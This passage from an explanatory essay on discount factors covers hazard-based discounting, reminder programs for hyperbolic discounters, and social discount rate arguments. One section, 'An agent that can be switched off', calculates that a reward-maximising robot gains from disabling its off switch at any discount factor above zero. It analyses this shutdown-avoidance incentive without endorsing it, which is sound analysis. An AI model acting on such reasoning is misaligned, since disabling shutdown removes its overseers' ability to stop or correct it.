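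**Trading reward for survival.** If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until termination, its expected total is 10 when the risk of termination is 10 per cent per step and 20 when the risk is 5 per cent. It would therefore give up as much as half of each reward to get the lower risk.

The agents with zeros in the last column still care about termination. Suppose the impatient agent receives 1 per step and faces a new, one-time risk of 5 per cent that the process ends after the current step. The future is worth 9 to it, so it would sacrifice up to 0.45 of reward to remove the risk. The exposed agent would sacrifice the same amount, because its future is also worth 9.

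### When an assistant treats a hyperbolic person as exponential

*When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that helps people reach distant goals. A health app might remind someone that physiotherapy will let them return to a favourite sport. In the model, a reminder makes the person more far-sighted for one step. The program has to predict when the person would otherwise settle for something closer, such as watching television.

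They assume that people discount by 1/(1 + kt), and compare two constant discount factors that the program could use in its model of the person:

- the mean-hazard factor, e^(−k), which treats the average hazard in Sozou's account as if it were known
- a factor of 1/(1 + k), which they call safe.

The safe factor, 1/(1 + k), comes from the case in which a hyperbolic person is most tempted. If the distraction is one step away and the goal two, the person values the distraction at its full reward and the goal at 1/(1 + k) of its reward. When both are further away, the extra step to the goal matters less. A program that multiplies rewards by 1/(1 + k) for every step therefore never overestimates the person's willingness to wait. Moore and colleagues prove that such a program never misses a necessary reminder, assuming that people and their environment behave predictably, effort has no cost,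 and the program treats its reminders as fully effective.

The mean-hazard factor also avoids missed reminders, but it leads to more unnecessary ones because it is smaller than the safe factor. At k = 1, the mean-hazard factor is 0.37 and the safe factor is 0.5. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and lies two steps away, while a distraction worth 0.4 is one step away. The person values the goal at 0.5 and will pursue it without help. A program with the safe factor predicts this correctly. A program with the mean-hazard factor calculates the goal's value as 0.37, which is less than the distraction's 0.4, so it sends an unnecessary reminder.

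The safe factor can also cause unnecessary reminders. If a distraction worth 0.7 is five steps away and the goal is six steps away, the person values them at 0.14 and 0.167 and chooses the goal. The program compares 0.7 with 0.5 and predicts that the person will choose the distraction.

The experiments dropped several of these assumptions. Moore and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states and ran each one five times. The simulated people had k between 0.1 and 5, made occasional mistakes and preferred to avoid effort. The program received a reward of 1 when the person reached the goal, −1 when they reached the distraction and −0.1 for each reminder. It had to learn how actions led from one state to another.

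A program that approximated the person's true hyperbolic discounting predicted their values more accurately than the exponential programs, but it more often failed to give a needed reminder and earned less. When it was given a correct model of how actions led from state to state, it did as well as a program with complete information. The problem therefore came from combining hyperbolic discounting with a poorly learned model of the environment. Using more samples to approximate the hyperbola did not solve it, and the method took several orders of magnitude more computing time.

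The mean-hazard program sent unnecessary reminders at a rate of 0.075, compared with 0.8 for a program that sent one at every step. The safe factor lowered the rate further and earned more overall, especially with very short-sighted people, but the mean-hazard factor did better for people with a small k. A program that estimated a discount factor during training generally did worse than the safe factor when the goal was near, but the difference was smaller for more distant goals.

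The program's rewards partly explain why caution worked well. Each reminder reduces the reward by 0.1, and a successful one can change the outcome from −1 to 1. If a single reminder is enough, it is worth sending whenever there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the person needs it. If people tended to delete an app that interrupted them, unnecessary reminders would do more harm and a less cautious discount factor might do better.

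The people in the study were all simulated, and their preferences did not reverse as time passed, so the results do not cover someone who plans to exercise tomorrow and changes their mind in the morning. Moore and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a program with an exponential model could plan help for such a person, such as encouraging them to commit in advance.

### An agent that can be switched off

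Dewanto and Gallagher write that a discount factor can represent random termination, such as someone shutting down a robot. They limit this to shutdowns that do not depend on the robot's actions, and warn that a constant factor may otherwise be inaccurate.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, faces a 10 per cent chance of shutdown after each step and can give up some reward once to disable its off switch. As with the careful action earlier, a fixed β of 0.9 leaves out the benefit of surviving, so the robot gains nothing in the model by disabling the switch.

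If the transition probabilities include shutdown, disabling the switch has a value that depends on the robot's impatience:

| Impatience factor | Value with the switch | Value without it | Gain from disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 | 90.8 |

With a lower discount factor, the robot will give up less reward to disable the switch, but it still gains from disabling it at any factor above zero, because it earns nothing after shutdown. This holds for a planner that knows its situation and maximises its discounted reward. A trained system's behaviour also depends on whether it learned that it could affect the switch.

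### What a planner should correct

Suppose a person takes 10 now instead of 12 in two years. A planner, such as a government or a pension provider, could make them wait. Whether this would help the person depends on why they chose the 10.

If the later payment has a 10 per cent chance of being lost each year, it is worth 12 × 0.81 = 9.72 on average. Making the person wait would leave them worse off, so the planner should treat the hazard as a fact about the world. If the person overestimates the hazard, the planner can tell them the true figure. If that figure is 2 per cent a year, the later payment is worth 11.5 on average, and the person has their own reason to wait.

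If the person chose the 10 because they might forget to claim the 12, forcing them to wait would also give them 9.72 on average. But the planner can send a reminder or pay the money automatically, and the person then receives the full 12. This correction does not override what they want, because they preferred the 12 and only risked forgetting to claim it.

A user of the health app may also discount hyperbolically because they doubt that treatment will work or that they will stay well enough to benefit. This may be a sensible response to risk, and making them more far-sighted would help only if the doubt is mistaken.

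Impatience is harder to judge because the planner has no mistaken belief or obstacle to correct. Economists usually defer to the person's own choices and use the market interest rate to evaluate public projects. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, object that this is justified only if people's preferences over all choices, including past ones, stay the same over time.

### The case for a more patient planner

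*Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2023) explains the argument with a person who discounts both the future and the past, by a factor of β for each year ahead and μ for each year back. At 30, this person cares more about consumption at 30 than at 40. By 40 the preference has reversed, and they may regret having spent so much ten years earlier.

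This person still keeps to every plan, because their forward discounting is exponential. Market interest rates reflect β but not the later regret, because a person at 40 cannot go back and trade at 30. The abstract of *The social discount rate*, on Caplin's website, describes private choices as the most short-sighted Pareto optimum. A Pareto optimum here is an outcome where none of the person's selves can be made better off without making another worse off. Private choices are the most short-sighted because they give all the weight to the current self.

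Suppose β = μ = 0.96 and a person consumes the same amount at both dates. A public project costs the person a small amount now and returns 1.3 times that amount in ten years. The current self multiplies the return by 0.96^10 ≈ 0.665, so it values the return at 0.86 per unit of cost and rejects the project. The self ten years later values the return at the full 1.3 and the past cost at only 0.665, so it is glad if the project went ahead. The table gives the smallest return per 100 invested that a planner would accept for different weights on the later self.

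| Weight on the later self | Past discounted at μ = 0.96 | Past not discounted (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 |
| 10% | 138 | 143 |
| 50% | 100 | 120 |

When the planner weights both selves equally and β = μ, it does not discount. The required return for the later self alone is (βμ)^T times the market return over T years, or 66 in this example. The 2023 paper prints this factor as (μ/β)^T, which does not follow from its formulas.

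People often make a similar argument for future generations, but Caplin and Leahy find it weaker. A government that wants to help the young can tax the old and give the money to the young in the same year. By repeating such transfers, it can give a future generation the full market return instead of investing in a project that earns less. It cannot do this for two selves of one person, because they never exist in the same year, so only saving and investment can move resources from a person at 30 to the same person at 40.

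The main objection is that these projects make the current self worse off. Caplin and Leahy concede that the projects are not Pareto improvements, and that the planner approves them only because it gives future selves more weight than the market does. The result depends on the size of that weight, which they do not derive. Someone who thinks only a person's present preferences should count will give later selves no weight and keep the market rate. The objection is weaker if people discount hyperbolically, because the current self may then welcome an investment that later selves cannot spend too early.

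The reason for discounting the past raises another difficulty. Caplin and Leahy suggest that imperfect memory may make past experience less vivid. But a planner who corrects for forgetting should also correct the later self's view of the past. The required return is then the one in the last column of the table, which at equal weights is 120 instead of 100. The planner is still more patient than the market, because the current self discounts the future while the later self weights both dates equally. The two selves agree only if μ = 1/β, which means that past experiences matter more than present ones.

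People may also take their later selves into account already, as the savers in Ray and colleagues' model do. Market interest rates would then reflect part of the later self's view, and a planner who added that view at full weight would count that part twice. Ray and colleagues suggest that this concern can come from parents, because a child who adopts a parent's outlook plans partly from the position of an older person. They cite higher saving in East Asia, where they consider family ties strong. From 1980 to 2013, average national saving was 28 per cent in Japan, 32 per cent in South Korea and 42 per cent in China, compared with 16 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in Germany. Economic growth, pensions and the age of the population also affect saving, so a planner cannot infer from these figures how much weight people already give to their later selves.
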